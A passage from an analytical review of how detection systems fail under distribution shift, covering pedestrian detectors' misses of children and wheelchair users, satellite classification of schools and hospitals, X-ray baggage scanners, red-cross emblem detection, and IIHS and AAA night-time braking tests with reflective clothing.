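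The sample of 591 children is large enough for the main finding. For a single detector that misses about 44 per cent of them, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 4 points either way. The comparisons by lighting and weather use far fewer children. The age gap grew from 22.45 points by day to 25.48 by night, but EuroCity-Night contains only 68 children, which gives a margin of about 12 points. Averaging over eight detectors helps little, since all eight were tested on the same children. In rain, every detector's miss rate for children is a multiple of 5 per cent, which is consistent with a sample of only 20. The paper notes that three of the pedestrian-only detectors no longer had a significant age gap in rain. But the average gap was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 without it, so the tiny sample probably explains the loss of significance.

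Darkness had a clearer effect on the gap between women and men. In the first version of the study, the two miss rates were almost equal by day, but at night the detectors missed 40.05 per cent of women and 36.55 per cent of men. The gap at night was significant for six of the eight detectors. The night images contain more than a thousand people of each sex, so chance is a less likely explanation here. The paper proposes brightening dark images before the detector receives them. This may help, but the evidence for it is that detectors do better on images that were already bright, and software cannot restore detail the camera never recorded.

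The study's figures for skin tone changed greatly between versions. The first version reported that the detectors missed dark-skinned people more often by 7.52 points on average, and King's College London put this finding in the headline of its press statement, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. Almost all of the gap came from YOLOX (31 points) and RetinaNet (28 points), while the other six detectors averaged close to zero. In the later version, YOLOX missed dark-skinned people slightly less often than light-skinned people in dry weather. The miss rates for children changed for all four general detectors but stayed identical for the four pedestrian-only ones, which suggests that the team changed how it ran or scored the general detectors. The age gap was present in all eight detectors, so it changed little, from 19.67 to 20.14 points.

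The annotators guessed all of these groups from people's appearance. They agreed closely on age, but they may have made the same mistakes. If they tended to take small figures for children, the age labels partly reflect size, with some short adults labeled as children and some tall teenagers as adults.

### Small in the picture or rare in the data

An audit of older methods had already found a gap between children and adults. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, took the published results of 33 detection methods on a set of urban photographs and added his own age and sex labels. The miss rate was higher for children than for adults with 27 of the methods, including the best 24. The paper gives the average gap as "0.04 percentage points", but this figure is evidently a fraction, equal to 4 percentage points, since the miss rate for children was 1.3 times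 that for adults. The gap between the sexes was about 1 percentage point and not significant.

About 41 of the 589 people in the test (7 per cent) were children, so a gap of 4 points corresponds to fewer than two children. The agreement among so many methods is stronger evidence, but all of them were tested on the same children, and if a few of those children were in awkward positions, most methods would have missed them.

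Brandão offered two explanations. Children may be rare in the training data, because they are a minority of the population and spend much of the day in school. They may also be harder to detect, because they are small and because they run, bend down and sit more than adults do. Collecting more pictures of children would address their rarity in the data, but addressing their small size would require a sharper camera or slower driving near children.

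A person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance, so a child 1 metre tall at 30 metres looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 52.5 metres. The first version of *Bias Behind the Wheel* compared box sizes and found that children and undetected people both tended to have small boxes. Size could therefore explain why detectors miss children more often, but so could rarity, because the comparison did not match children with adults of the same height in the image. Brandão used only people seen from nearby to reduce the effect of size, and the gap remained. However, a child in that group still covers fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance.

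Because these studies set minimum pixel heights, they also exclude some pedestrians whom a fast-moving car would need to detect in time to brake. *Descriptor* (2026), which introduces a dataset of thermal driving images, takes 50 metres as the distance at which a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian to brake in time. It calculates that a child 1 metre tall would be 16.5 or 23.3 pixels high at that distance, depending on the sensor. Thermal cameras usually have fewer pixels than ordinary ones, so these heights do not apply directly to ordinary cameras, but both are less than half the 50-pixel minimum in *Bias Behind the Wheel*.

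*Beyond Overall Accuracy* did control for height in the image, but it examined posture instead of age. It covers 194,909 people taller than 60 pixels in images from 31 European cities. The dataset records which way each person faced and marks 17 joints on each, which Khoshkdahan and colleagues used to work out automatically whether the legs were together, whether an elbow was bent and which joints were hidden.

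At a threshold of 0.25, the average gaps across eight detectors were as follows:

- People with straight legs close together had a miss rate 6.8 points higher than people with their legs apart or a knee bent.
- People with straight arms had a miss rate 4.9 points higher than people with a bent elbow.
- People seen from the side had a miss rate 3.0 points higher than people seen from the front, and 6.3 points higher than people seen from behind.
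- A hidden ankle, knee or hip raised the miss rate by 21.1 points on average, compared with 12.2 for a hidden joint in the arms or shoulders and 4.7 for a hidden part of the head.

The gap for side views is a particular concern because a driver usually sees someone who is crossing the road from the side.

The researchers then repeated the comparisons using only people more than 110 pixels tall. Every gap kept its direction. The posture and orientation gaps changed by less than 1.5 points on average, with the orientation gaps slightly wider. Posture therefore affects detection even when the person is large in the image, so size cannot be the only reason detectors miss people.

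Rarity does not explain the differences in miss rate between postures well either. Three quarters of the people in the dataset had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than the quarter with a bent elbow. The detectors missed people seen from behind least often, although they were the smallest of the three orientation groups. These proportions come from the test images and may differ in the training images, but straight arms are unlikely to be rare on any street. Some postures may produce a more distinctive outline.

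The study has no age labels, so it doesn't settle the question for children, but it makes posture a plausible contributor alongside size and rarity. A decisive experiment would compare children with adults of the same height in the image and in similar postures, then retrain the detector on more images of children and repeat the comparison.

The result for hidden legs suggests a further danger for children, because a parked car that hides an adult up to the hips can hide a small child almost completely. Both age studies left out people who were largely hidden, so they may understate the gap in detection between children and adults on a street lined with parked cars.

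### Detectors in other cities

These comparisons all divide people within a single dataset. A cross-dataset test instead trains a detector on images from one set of cities and runs it on images from another. Hasan and colleagues' *Generalizable pedestrian detection* drew attention to the problem of generalizing across datasets in 2021. According to Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the project built on a Cascade R-CNN-type detector and trained it first on large, varied datasets and then on pedestrian images such as those in CityPersons.

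In the posture study, the Cascade R-CNN from this project missed 5.6 per cent of people at a threshold of 0.25, compared with an average of 22.5 per cent across all eight detectors. It also had the smallest posture gaps. The varied training is a plausible reason, but the detectors also differ in architecture, so the comparison cannot show how much the training contributed.

*Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) trained seven copies of the YOLOv7 detector with identical settings on different data. It scored them by mean average precision, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds and is 100 per cent for a perfect detector. The copy trained only on KITTI, a driving dataset from the German city of Karlsruhe, scored 11.1 per cent on pedestrians in BDD100k. That was 56.2 points below the result for training on BDD100k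 itself, which was therefore about 67 per cent. The loss was far smaller in the other direction, with a copy trained only on BDD100k scoring 64.1 per cent on KITTI.

The error bound for domain adaptation cannot explain this difference, because its distance between the two sets of inputs and its lowest combined error are the same in both directions. The difference more likely comes from the training data. BDD100k covers several cities and different times of day, so it includes many of the conditions in KITTI, while KITTI includes far fewer of the conditions in BDD100k. BDD100k is also larger, and the experiment does not separate the effect of more images from the effect of more varied ones.

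The skin-tone figures in *Bias Behind the Wheel* contain a similar result, although the study was not designed to measure it. All the people with skin-tone labels are in BDD100k, the American dataset. In the first version of the paper, CSP missed 38 per cent of adults across the four datasets but more than 60 per cent of the people with skin-tone labels. Faster R-CNN missed only 4 to 7 per cent of the same people, so most of them were detectable. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a version of CSP trained on CityPersons. If Li and colleagues used the same version, these figures show how a detector trained on images of European streets performed on American ones.

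Detectors also missed a higher share of children than of adults on CityPersons. Several of the detectors were trained on images from the same source as that dataset, so unfamiliar streets do not explain the age gap. An ordinary held-out test of those detectors would have revealed the gap if anyone had counted the children separately.

Some of the loss in a cross-dataset test comes from differences in labelling rather than a failure to recognise people. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that datasets differ both in what their images look like and in which categories their annotators use, so these tests mix two effects. Suppose one dataset labels cyclists "person" and another labels them "rider". A detector trained on the first and tested for pedestrians on the second will lose precision for boxes that its training labels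 would have counted as correct. Researchers therefore have to match the label lists before they can attribute the rest of the loss to differences in the images.

### Larger pretrained models

Many current detectors start from a model already trained on a large, general collection of images. A larger model of this kind might narrow the gaps between groups. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* allows a limited test of this because it includes a small and a large version of YOLOv12 (S and X), both trained on COCO, a general collection of everyday photographs.

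The larger model was more accurate overall but had slightly wider gaps in miss rate between groups of people. At a threshold of 0.25, it missed 18.9 per cent of people, while the smaller model missed 19.8 per cent. The gap between people with their legs together and people with their legs apart was 12.1 percentage points for the larger model and 11.4 for the smaller one. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by about 33 points in both. At a threshold of 0.75, the larger model missed 51 per cent of people and the smaller one missed 62 per cent, but the gap for leg position was 15.7 points for the larger model and 12.6 for the smaller one.

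More training on relevant images had a larger effect. Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained the small model further on CityPersons. At a threshold of 0.25, the extra misses caused by a hidden left ankle fell from 32.7 to 20.9 percentage points. At 0.75, the gap for leg position fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points. But at the lower threshold, the gap between side and back views grew from 3.7 to 7.9 points, and the overall miss rate rose from 19.8 to 22.9 per cent. An engineer who trains a detector further to reduce one gap should therefore measure the others again.

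This evidence is weak because it comes from only two sizes of one model, YOLOv12. Both are compact detectors designed for speed, and the result may not hold for the much larger models that learn from images and text together. The table above gives another small reason for caution, since the general detectors missed fewer people of every age than the pedestrian-only ones but had higher ratios of missed children to missed adults.

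### People with wheelchairs and other mobility aids

Wheelchair users are hard to study in this way because few street images contain them. Li and colleagues left disability out of their comparison, saying that annotators could not identify it consistently in images from vehicles. Researchers have therefore built special datasets, the early ones indoors. In *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot*, Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017) trained a detector on depth images, which record distance instead of colour. It distinguished people on foot from people with crutches, walkers or wheelchairs, so that a robot could be more careful around those who needed it. The system combined detections over time to handle people passing behind one another.

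*Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) reviews the available datasets. One has more than 17,000 images, but all come from indoor settings such as hospitals, which limits its use for streets. Another has 5,819 images, and the system built on it detects the person and the mobility aid separately, then links them if they are close together.

For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed volunteers outdoors with wheelchairs, canes and walkers, and sorted them into nine categories, including people who push an empty wheelchair. Of the seven detectors they compared, YOLOX, Deformable DETR and Faster R-CNN performed best. The comparison helps engineers who have such images for training choose a detector. To estimate the danger from existing systems, researchers would have to run a detector trained on ordinary street images and compare its miss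 rates for wheelchair users and people on foot.

The posture results are a poor guide to how often detectors miss wheelchair users. A wheelchair user has bent knees, which were associated with fewer misses, but the chair may hide parts of the legs, which was associated with many more. The people in the posture study were also mostly standing or walking, so neither result necessarily applies to someone who is seated.

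Missed detections are also harder to count for people in wheelchairs. *PMMA* has separate categories for a person being pushed in a wheelchair, the person pushing, and the whole group. If a detector draws one box around both people, that box may overlap too little with the seated person's labelled box to count as a detection. The test would then record a miss, even though a car that braked for the box would stop for both people.

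### From still images to moving cars

A car receives many images of a pedestrian as it approaches, so a miss in one image need not lead to a collision. If the images were independent, a child with a miss rate of 43.89 per cent would go undetected in ten images in a row only about 3 times in 10,000. That would still be more than 400 times as often as an adult, compared with 1.85 times as often in a single image. Real images are not independent, because a child who is half hidden or crouching in one image is usually still so in the next.

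Cars also differ from these experiments in their equipment. Brandão notes that many autonomous vehicles use lidar, which may have its own gaps if children are rare in its training data. The headline of the King's College London press statement refers to driverless cars, but the study tested research detectors on stored images. Manufacturers train their own detectors on their own data, and the statement calls on them to be more open about that training and about how well the detectors perform. Without that information, outsiders can measure a commercial system only by its behaviour, for example by driving the car towards a child-sized dummy on a test track.

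## Dataset experiments on weapons, protected emblems and civilian buildings

There is much less public evidence on weapons, protected emblems and civilian buildings than on pedestrians. Most of it comes from projects with other aims, such as mapping land use, connecting schools to the internet or screening baggage. Researchers have measured how well building classifiers perform in new places and later years, and how well detectors of prohibited items work with a different X-ray scanner. The work on emblems described below consists of one demonstration and one design proposal, neither of which includes an error rate.

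### Civilian buildings in satellite images

*Functional Map of the World* (Christie, Fendley and colleagues, 2017) presents a dataset of more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries. Each image has a box around a building or piece of land, labelled by its purpose. The 62 labels include hospitals, educational institutions and military facilities. The classifier is given the box and only has to name what is inside it, which is easier than searching a whole city.

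The researchers tested several classifiers on held-out images with a mix of places and categories similar to that of the training images. They scored each category by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. One classifier used only the images, and another used only metadata such as the rough location, date, camera angle and size of the box.

| Category | F1, images only | F1, metadata only |
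|---|---|---|
| Recreational facility | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Single-unit residential | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Place of worship | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Military facility | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Educational institution | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Hospital | 0.39 | 0.01 |

Hospitals and schools are therefore hard to recognise from above even under familiar conditions. The score for military facilities is worrying because a classifier without access to the image did almost as well as one with it. A system that uses metadata could classify a compound as military partly because of its size or location, which would be a shortcut like the bubbles in the insect photographs.

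Combining the classifier's outputs for pictures of the same place on different dates raised the average F1 from 0.618 to 0.678. This helps when some pictures are unclear, but it assumes the building's purpose has not changed. If a barracks had become a school, the older pictures would count in favour of "military facility".

*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for distribution shift, turned this dataset into the land-use test that Miller and colleagues later used. The researchers trained its standard network on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, then tested it on images of other locations, both from those years and from 2016 to 2018. The accuracies below are averages over three training runs.

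| Region | 2002–2013 | 2016–2018 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% | −6.7 |

Accuracy in the worst region, the benchmark's main score, fell from 58.3 to 32.3 per cent. This understates the loss in Africa, because Africa was the second-best region on the older images. The failure appears only when the results are divided by both region and year. Tests in every region on images from the training years would have shown no problem in Africa, and the average across regions on newer images would have shown a modest loss.

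To test whether newer African images were harder to classify, the researchers replaced half the training images with images from 2013 to 2018, keeping the total the same. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent, so much of the loss came from the age of the training data. Three training methods designed for distribution shift achieved 30.0 to 31.7 per cent, no better than ordinary training.

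The rest of the explanation is less certain. *WILDS* suggests that label shift may contribute, because the African images contain fewer recreational facilities, which are easy to recognise, and more single-unit houses, which are harder. But this could explain a fall over time only if the mix of buildings also changed within Africa, and across the whole dataset the mix changed little between the two periods. A shortage of training images is not a sufficient explanation either. Miller and colleagues note that Oceania has even fewer than Africa, yet models still performed best there. *WILDS* suggests that buildings in Oceania may look more like those in well-covered regions and that Africa may have changed more over the period, but it tests neither idea. It reports no sharp drop after a new satellite sensor came into use in 2014.

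Conditions also vary greatly within a continent, so *OT on the Map* (2026) divides the data by country instead and keeps the 25 countries or regions with the most training images. Many countries at war have too few images for such a test. Christie and colleagues list 18,750 image sequences from the United States, but only 132 from Sudan, 35 from Afghanistan and 19 from the Palestinian territories.

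Newer work starts from larger pretrained models. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) further trained four versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on general images and their captions, and reports that its training method consistently improved accuracy under changes of place and time. However, it describes a test on 17 countries absent from the training data, whereas *WILDS* splits the images by year and includes all five regions in each split. Their scores may therefore not be comparable. The result also does not show how much a model pretrained on satellite images would help, since CLIP was pretrained on general ones.

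A hospital labelled as a school and a hospital labelled as a military facility are equal errors in these accuracy figures, although a system would treat only the first as protected.

### Finding schools from space

A classifier that only has to decide whether an image contains a school can do much better than one with 62 categories. UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union need such classifiers for Giga, a programme to connect every school to the internet, because many governments lack coordinates for their schools. Tingzon, Ozturk and Dotu (2024), in *Large-scale School Mapping using Weakly Supervised Deep Learning for Universal School Connectivity*, trained classifiers on satellite images from ten African countries, each covering 300 by 300 metres.

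The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and has a maximum of 1. The best model for each country scored between 0.966 (Kenya) and 0.998 (Benin and Rwanda) on held-out test images from that country. These scores are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the best models by their results on those same images.

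The team also tested each country's model in the other nine countries. Models generally worked well in nearby countries, such as Benin and Ghana. The model for Botswana, which had 868 schools in its data, worked less well elsewhere than the model for Ghana, which had 7,425. Only a regional model trained on all ten countries did well everywhere. But its training images came from the same ten countries, so the result does not show that it would work in a country outside the training data.

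Within a single country, the regional model did about as well as the local one. *Automated School Location Mapping at Scale from Satellite Imagery* (Maduako, Yi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier UNICEF study, reported a clearer benefit from regional training. In Kenya, for example, a model trained on Kenyan and Rwandan schools beat one trained on Kenyan schools alone. A global model did worst, which the researchers attributed to the variety of schools across continents. The studies may disagree because the local models in the later one were already close to the maximum score. Tingzon and colleagues also point out that earlier studies, including the 2022 one, took many non-school images from forests, deserts and water. Those are easy to tell from schools, so they can inflate a score.

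Both projects selected schools that people can recognise from above. For the 2022 study, five expert mappers compared the recorded locations with satellite images. Of the 85,405 locations in the final table, they confirmed a school at 54 per cent, could not tell at 37 per cent and clearly saw no school at 9 per cent. In Honduras, they confirmed only 24 per cent. Some of the coordinates were probably wrong, but some schools must look like the buildings around them. Tingzon and colleagues removed images in which the school was missing or indistinguishable from its surroundings. Their scores therefore apply to visually recognisable schools, and a school in an ordinary house or a converted barracks could easily have dropped out of the data before testing.

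The team's Senegal model found 99.7 per cent of schools in held-out images at its chosen threshold, but in a nationwide scan its detections matched only 6,983 of the 9,033 schools in the government data, or 77 per cent. The scan used a higher threshold (0.5 instead of 0.355), and some government coordinates are far from the actual school, so lower accuracy does not account for the whole difference.

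The model also produced 5,369 school detections that matched no government record. Officials estimate that about 20 per cent of school locations are missing from their data, which would mean about 2,260 schools if the 9,033 are the other 80 per cent. At most another 2,050 detections could be registered schools with wrong coordinates. On these rough figures, the remaining 1,000 or so detections are probably not schools.

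Label shift would lead one to expect such false alarms. The test contained two non-school images for every school, and at the chosen threshold 94 per cent of the images the model reported as schools were schools, which gives a false alarm rate of about 3.2 per cent. If only one image in twenty contained a school, the model's precision would fall from 94 per cent to about 62 per cent.

For Giga, false alarms matter less than misses, because officials can check a detection on a map or send someone to look. *A Multi-tiered Human-in-the-loop Approach for Interactive School Mapping Using Earth Observation* (2025) continues this approach by having people review the results. A military user who wanted to avoid schools would also worry most about misses. In Namibia, the model missed about 8 per cent of schools even on held-out images, and people had been able to recognise all of those schools.

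### Prohibited items on a different X-ray scanner

Baggage screening is a fairly clean test of how a classifier handles a new sensor, because there is no weather and the distance to the object hardly varies. A modern scanner sends X-rays of two energies through a bag and colours the image according to the materials inside, but machines differ in their colours and sharpness. A knife has the same label whichever machine produced the image, so switching machines is close to pure covariate shift.

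In 2022, Tao and colleagues introduced EDS, a benchmark with images from three X-ray scanners. Researchers train a detector on images from one scanner and test it on images from another, which gives six combinations. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025) compared several kinds of detector on EDS. Those with transformer components, which relate distant parts of an image to one another, performed better when the scanner changed. On PIDray, a dataset of deliberately hidden items, detectors built from convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, did better in most scenarios. A buyer therefore cannot assume that the design that is best at finding hidden items will also perform best on a new scanner.

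*ALDI-ray* (2025) adapted detectors to a new scanner using unlabelled images from it. On the EDS dataset, these detectors outperformed both detectors trained only on images from the original scanner and detectors adapted by other methods. This result is consistent with the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation, which concern what a method can guarantee for every possible change. When only the scanner changes, unlabelled images from the new one may be enough to correct for some of the difference.

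*CRaFT-XDet* (2026) calls reliable detection across scanners a critical challenge. It cites an evaluation by Isaac-Medina and colleagues on three X-ray datasets, in which distribution shift and heavy clutter substantially reduced accuracy.

Clutter makes such losses harder to interpret. If bags at scanner B are more crowded than at scanner A, even a detector trained at B will do worse there than one tested at A. *WILDS* recommends keeping the test images fixed and changing only the training data. Here, that means testing two detectors on the same bags from B, one trained on images from A and the other on images from B. The difference between their scores is the loss caused by training on the wrong scanner. *ALDI-ray* also compares adapted and unadapted detectors on the same test images, but the gain it reports measures only the part of the loss that adaptation recovers.

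Smugglers can also cause a shift on purpose. *CRaFT-XDet* describes X-Adv, a method for designing physical objects that confuse a detector by how they affect X-rays. Advanced detectors remained vulnerable to these objects.

Even a perfect detector of prohibited items would not be a threat detector, because scissors may be forbidden on an aircraft but harmless elsewhere. The results are also a poor guide to how well a detector would find guns in ordinary video, such as school-camera footage, where distance, lighting and hand position vary.

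### Red crosses on tents and trucks

An emblem should be easier to detect than a civilian or a threat, because the Geneva Conventions and their protocols specify what it looks like. In *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit*, Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) applied Faster R-CNN, one of the general detectors in the pedestrian studies, to video of a mobile military hospital. The detector drew boxes around tents and trucks and around the red crosses on them. A simple rule can then label a tent as marked if its box contains a red cross. The paper also includes highly magnified images in which a detector picks out a person with a white flag and people with raised hands.

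The demonstration shows that a standard detector can find a clear red cross in a clear image. It reports no miss rate or false alarm rate, and many frames of the same few tents are little better than one example. The paper explains that other conditions could be much harder, because darkness, dust and cloud can hide the marking and an infrared sensor may not distinguish its colours. A thermal camera records heat, so a red cross and its white background can look the same if they are equally warm. Size also matters, since a cross 3 metres wide would span only five pixels at the school-mapping images' resolution of 60 centimetres per pixel.

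Devitt and colleagues suggest that this technology could have saved medical workers in Yemen, where the Saudi-led coalition struck several hospitals by mistake. According to their account, those hospitals displayed a red crescent. A detector trained on red crosses cannot be expected to find a crescent unless its training data also includes crescents. The technology could also have helped only if the marking was visible to the sensors in use at the time.

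They argue that an emblem detector would be a safety net, because it can catch a person's mistake without reducing that person's own checks. This is a reasonable case for trying one, and a detector that finds even some missed emblems could save lives. But people may check less carefully if they expect a machine to do it. At Minab, some personnel reportedly expected the Maven system to catch outdated intelligence. Failing to detect an emblem is also very weak evidence that a building is military, since most civilian buildings never carry one and field hospitals may be in unmarked buildings.

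*A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) proposes making the emblem readable by several kinds of sensor. A protected hospital would transmit a radar signal. An approaching weapon would locate the signal's source, check the position in a database and send a radio request to an electronic tag at the hospital. If the tag answered, the weapon would abort the attack. A person could decide unclear cases.

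A weapon that receives a transmitted signal does not have to recognise a picture, so smoke and darkness matter less. Hinck and colleagues discuss many of the proposal's other weaknesses. An enemy could jam the signal or use it to protect a military site, and a state could switch off the receiver and blame a software fault. Hinck and colleagues suggest digital certificates, which an authority such as the International Committee of the Red Cross could issue and revoke. A certificate takes up 1 to 2 kilobytes, so it may not fit on a passive radio tag, which holds about 1 kilobyte.

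Wounded and surrendering people would still depend on a classifier, since they cannot carry a radar transmitter. Hinck and colleagues propose training one to recognize them by posture, using ordinary and infrared video shot by day and by night. They acknowledge that it would have to distinguish the wounded from soldiers lying in ambush, who are not protected but may look identical from a drone.

The paper is a design study and does not test detection. A useful test would use footage of the same marked sites from several distances, by day and at night, with and without smoke, from both colour and thermal cameras. It would also include unmarked sites and red crosses on unprotected objects, and report misses and false alarms separately for each condition.

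### How the losses compare

The land-use test had the largest measured loss in these studies, at 36.8 percentage points for Africa compared with 6.7 points for all images. The Senegal school scan fell about 22 points short of the held-out result, but the higher threshold, wrong coordinates and the earlier removal of unrecognisable schools all affect that comparison. For X-ray scanners, the gain from adaptation shows that at least some of the errors come from the change of machine rather than from difficult bags. The two emblem papers give no starting accuracy from which to calculate a loss.

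These differences do not show which task is harder, because the tests were set up differently. The land-use classifier chose among 62 categories and was wrong about 40 per cent of the time even on images from familiar years. The school classifier only had to identify schools, and the school buildings were ones that people had already found recognisable. A land-use test restricted to recognisable schools might show a smaller loss in performance, and a school test that included every registered school would probably show a larger one.

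None of these tests measures accuracy on buildings that have changed from military to civilian use, or on schools and hospitals damaged by shelling. The X-ray studies do not include people, so they cannot show whether a detector would treat a night watchman with a rifle as a threat.

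## Track tests of pedestrian braking systems

Pedestrian automatic emergency braking is a car system that detects a person ahead and applies the brakes if the driver does not. In 2025, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, and the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation, each published track tests of these systems. In both, a car that braked for a dummy in ordinary clothes did not brake at all when the dummy wore reflective material.

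A track test is strong evidence because testers can change one factor and keep the rest the same. In street photographs, two groups of people may also differ in distance, posture or background. On a track, the same car approaches the same dummy at the same speed. If the car brakes for a dummy in black clothes but not when reflective strips are added, the strips are the likely cause of the failure. Because the test covers the whole product, including headlights, sensors, software and brakes, the result is more relevant to safety than a score on stored images, but harder to attribute to the classifier.

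### Street lighting and reflective strips

Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested three small SUVs from 2023 for IIHS: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 40 km/h at night towards an adult-sized dummy entering a pedestrian crossing from either the near or the far side of the road.

The researchers dressed the dummy in one of four outfits: black clothes, black clothes with a reflective running jacket, black clothes with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide, or white clothes. The strips ran along the limbs and joints, because human drivers recognise a person quickly when they can see the limbs move. Light towers provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing. The US Federal Highway Administration recommends 20 lux. Two directions, four outfits and three light levels gave 24 combinations, all with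 low beams. Two more combinations used high beams, with the dummy in black on an unlit road.

The cars hit the dummy in 59 per cent of 167 trials. The rate was 84 per cent for the Honda, 88 per cent for the Mazda and 2 per cent for the Subaru, which had one collision in 53 trials. These rates depend on the mix of conditions the researchers chose, so they are not estimates of how often the cars would hit people on real roads.

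The Mazda hit the dummy slightly more often than the Honda but slowed more, by an average of 41 per cent compared with 22 per cent. The difference matters because a car that has lost half its speed has only a quarter of its original kinetic energy. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the press release for the study, gives the average speed reduction for each condition.

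| Car and street lighting | Black | Jacket | Strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda, none | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The strips had their clearest effect at 20 lux, where adding them to the black clothes cut the Mazda's average speed reduction from 84 per cent to zero and the Honda's from 39 per cent to zero. On the unlit road, the Honda with its low beams on did not slow for any outfit, so the test could not show whether the strips made its braking worse.

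Reflective clothing did not always reduce braking. The Mazda slowed more for the reflective jacket than for plain black clothing at 0 and 10 lux, but less at 20 lux. The Honda never slowed for the jacket.

Smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. The researchers ran at most three trials for each combination and stopped early when the results were clear, so each figure averages no more than six trials. A single run could therefore change an average by 17 points or more. This may be why the Honda appeared to do better for white clothes at 10 lux than at 20. Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests because they had few cars and the cars differed widely.

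When the dummy wore black on the unlit road, high beams raised the Honda's reduction from 0 to 40 per cent and the Mazda's from 30 to 68. According to IIHS, earlier research on crash records found that pedestrian braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27 per cent overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads.

The Subaru stopped in time in every trial but one, in which the dummy wore strips at 10 lux. The press release says the car slowed by more than 80 per cent in that trial, but that figure is probably the average for the condition. According to the study, the Subaru slowed by an average of 98 per cent over all 53 trials. If it slowed by 100 per cent in the other 52, it must have slowed by about 20 per cent or less in the one that failed.

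### Certified work clothing

Kidd and Spivey did not determine whether the same failure would occur with the clothing road workers usually wear, which has reflective strips on bright orange or yellow material rather than black. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (October 2025) describes tests with a fluorescent shirt and trousers that meet Class 3 of the US standard for high-visibility clothing. The testers used four cars: a 2024 Honda Accord and a 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3.

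An adult dummy crossed in front of each car at walking pace. The driver held the car at 40 km/h until it gave a warning, then released the accelerator without braking. At night the cars used low beams and there was no street lighting. AAA reports five valid runs for each car in each condition. The table shows the number of runs in which the car avoided the dummy.

| Car | Day, standard clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, standard clothes | Night, high-visibility |
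|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

With standard clothes at night, the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs (60 per cent). Earlier versions of the same models had hit it in all 16 night runs of AAA's 2019 test. Every model improved, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, but the test cannot separate the effect of better software from that of better cameras or headlights. AAA's *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), a fact sheet on the same tests, also reports 95 per cent avoidance by day with high-visibility clothing, which is 19 of 20 runs.

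The average for night runs with high-visibility clothing was 13 of 20, slightly better than with standard clothes, but the Honda did worse. With standard clothes it braked in three of five runs and avoided the dummy in two. With high-visibility clothing it gave no warning, did not brake, and hit the dummy at full speed in every run.

Five runs alone are too few to establish this effect for the Honda. If the clothing made no difference and the car happened to brake in three of the ten night runs, there would be about a one in twelve chance that all three were standard-clothing runs. The Chevrolet's improvement from one to three could even more easily be due to chance. The Honda result is more convincing alongside the IIHS study, in which a different Honda model never slowed for either reflective outfit, although the two models may not use the same system.

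The AAA test had two other limitations. The testers completed the runs in standard clothes before those in high-visibility clothing, so anything else that changed during the night could have affected the comparison. Alternating the outfits would have avoided this. The Honda Accord had been driven 31,626 miles, while none of the other cars had reached 6,000. A dealership had calibrated the Accord's sensors before the tests and the car did well by day, so a general fault is unlikely, but testing a second Accord would have been a useful check.

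### Collisions without a missed detection

A car can detect a pedestrian and still hit them. The AAA records list warnings, braking and impacts separately, which helps identify such cases. In all five daytime runs with the dummy in standard clothes, the Tesla gave a warning at least 23 metres away but never applied the emergency brakes. In three runs, the electric motor slowed the car when the driver released the accelerator, just enough to miss the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres. In the other two, the car hit the dummy at about 26 km/h. The system had evidently detected something ahead, so the fault was probably in how it determined when to brake.

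A late detection, like a missed one, can also end in a collision. A car braking as hard as dry asphalt usually allows needs about 6.3 metres to stop from 40 km/h. In night runs with the dummy in standard clothes, the Honda stopped in time when it began braking 8.9 or 9.9 metres away, but hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h when it began at 5.9 metres. The Toyota always began braking at least 12 metres away.

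Whether a car hits the dummy also depends on how hard it brakes, so the collision count is not the detector's miss rate. In one night run, the Chevrolet began braking 8.9 metres from the dummy and stopped before reaching it. In another, it began braking at 8.8 metres but braked less hard and hit the dummy at 35 km/h.

### Why the reflective strips might matter

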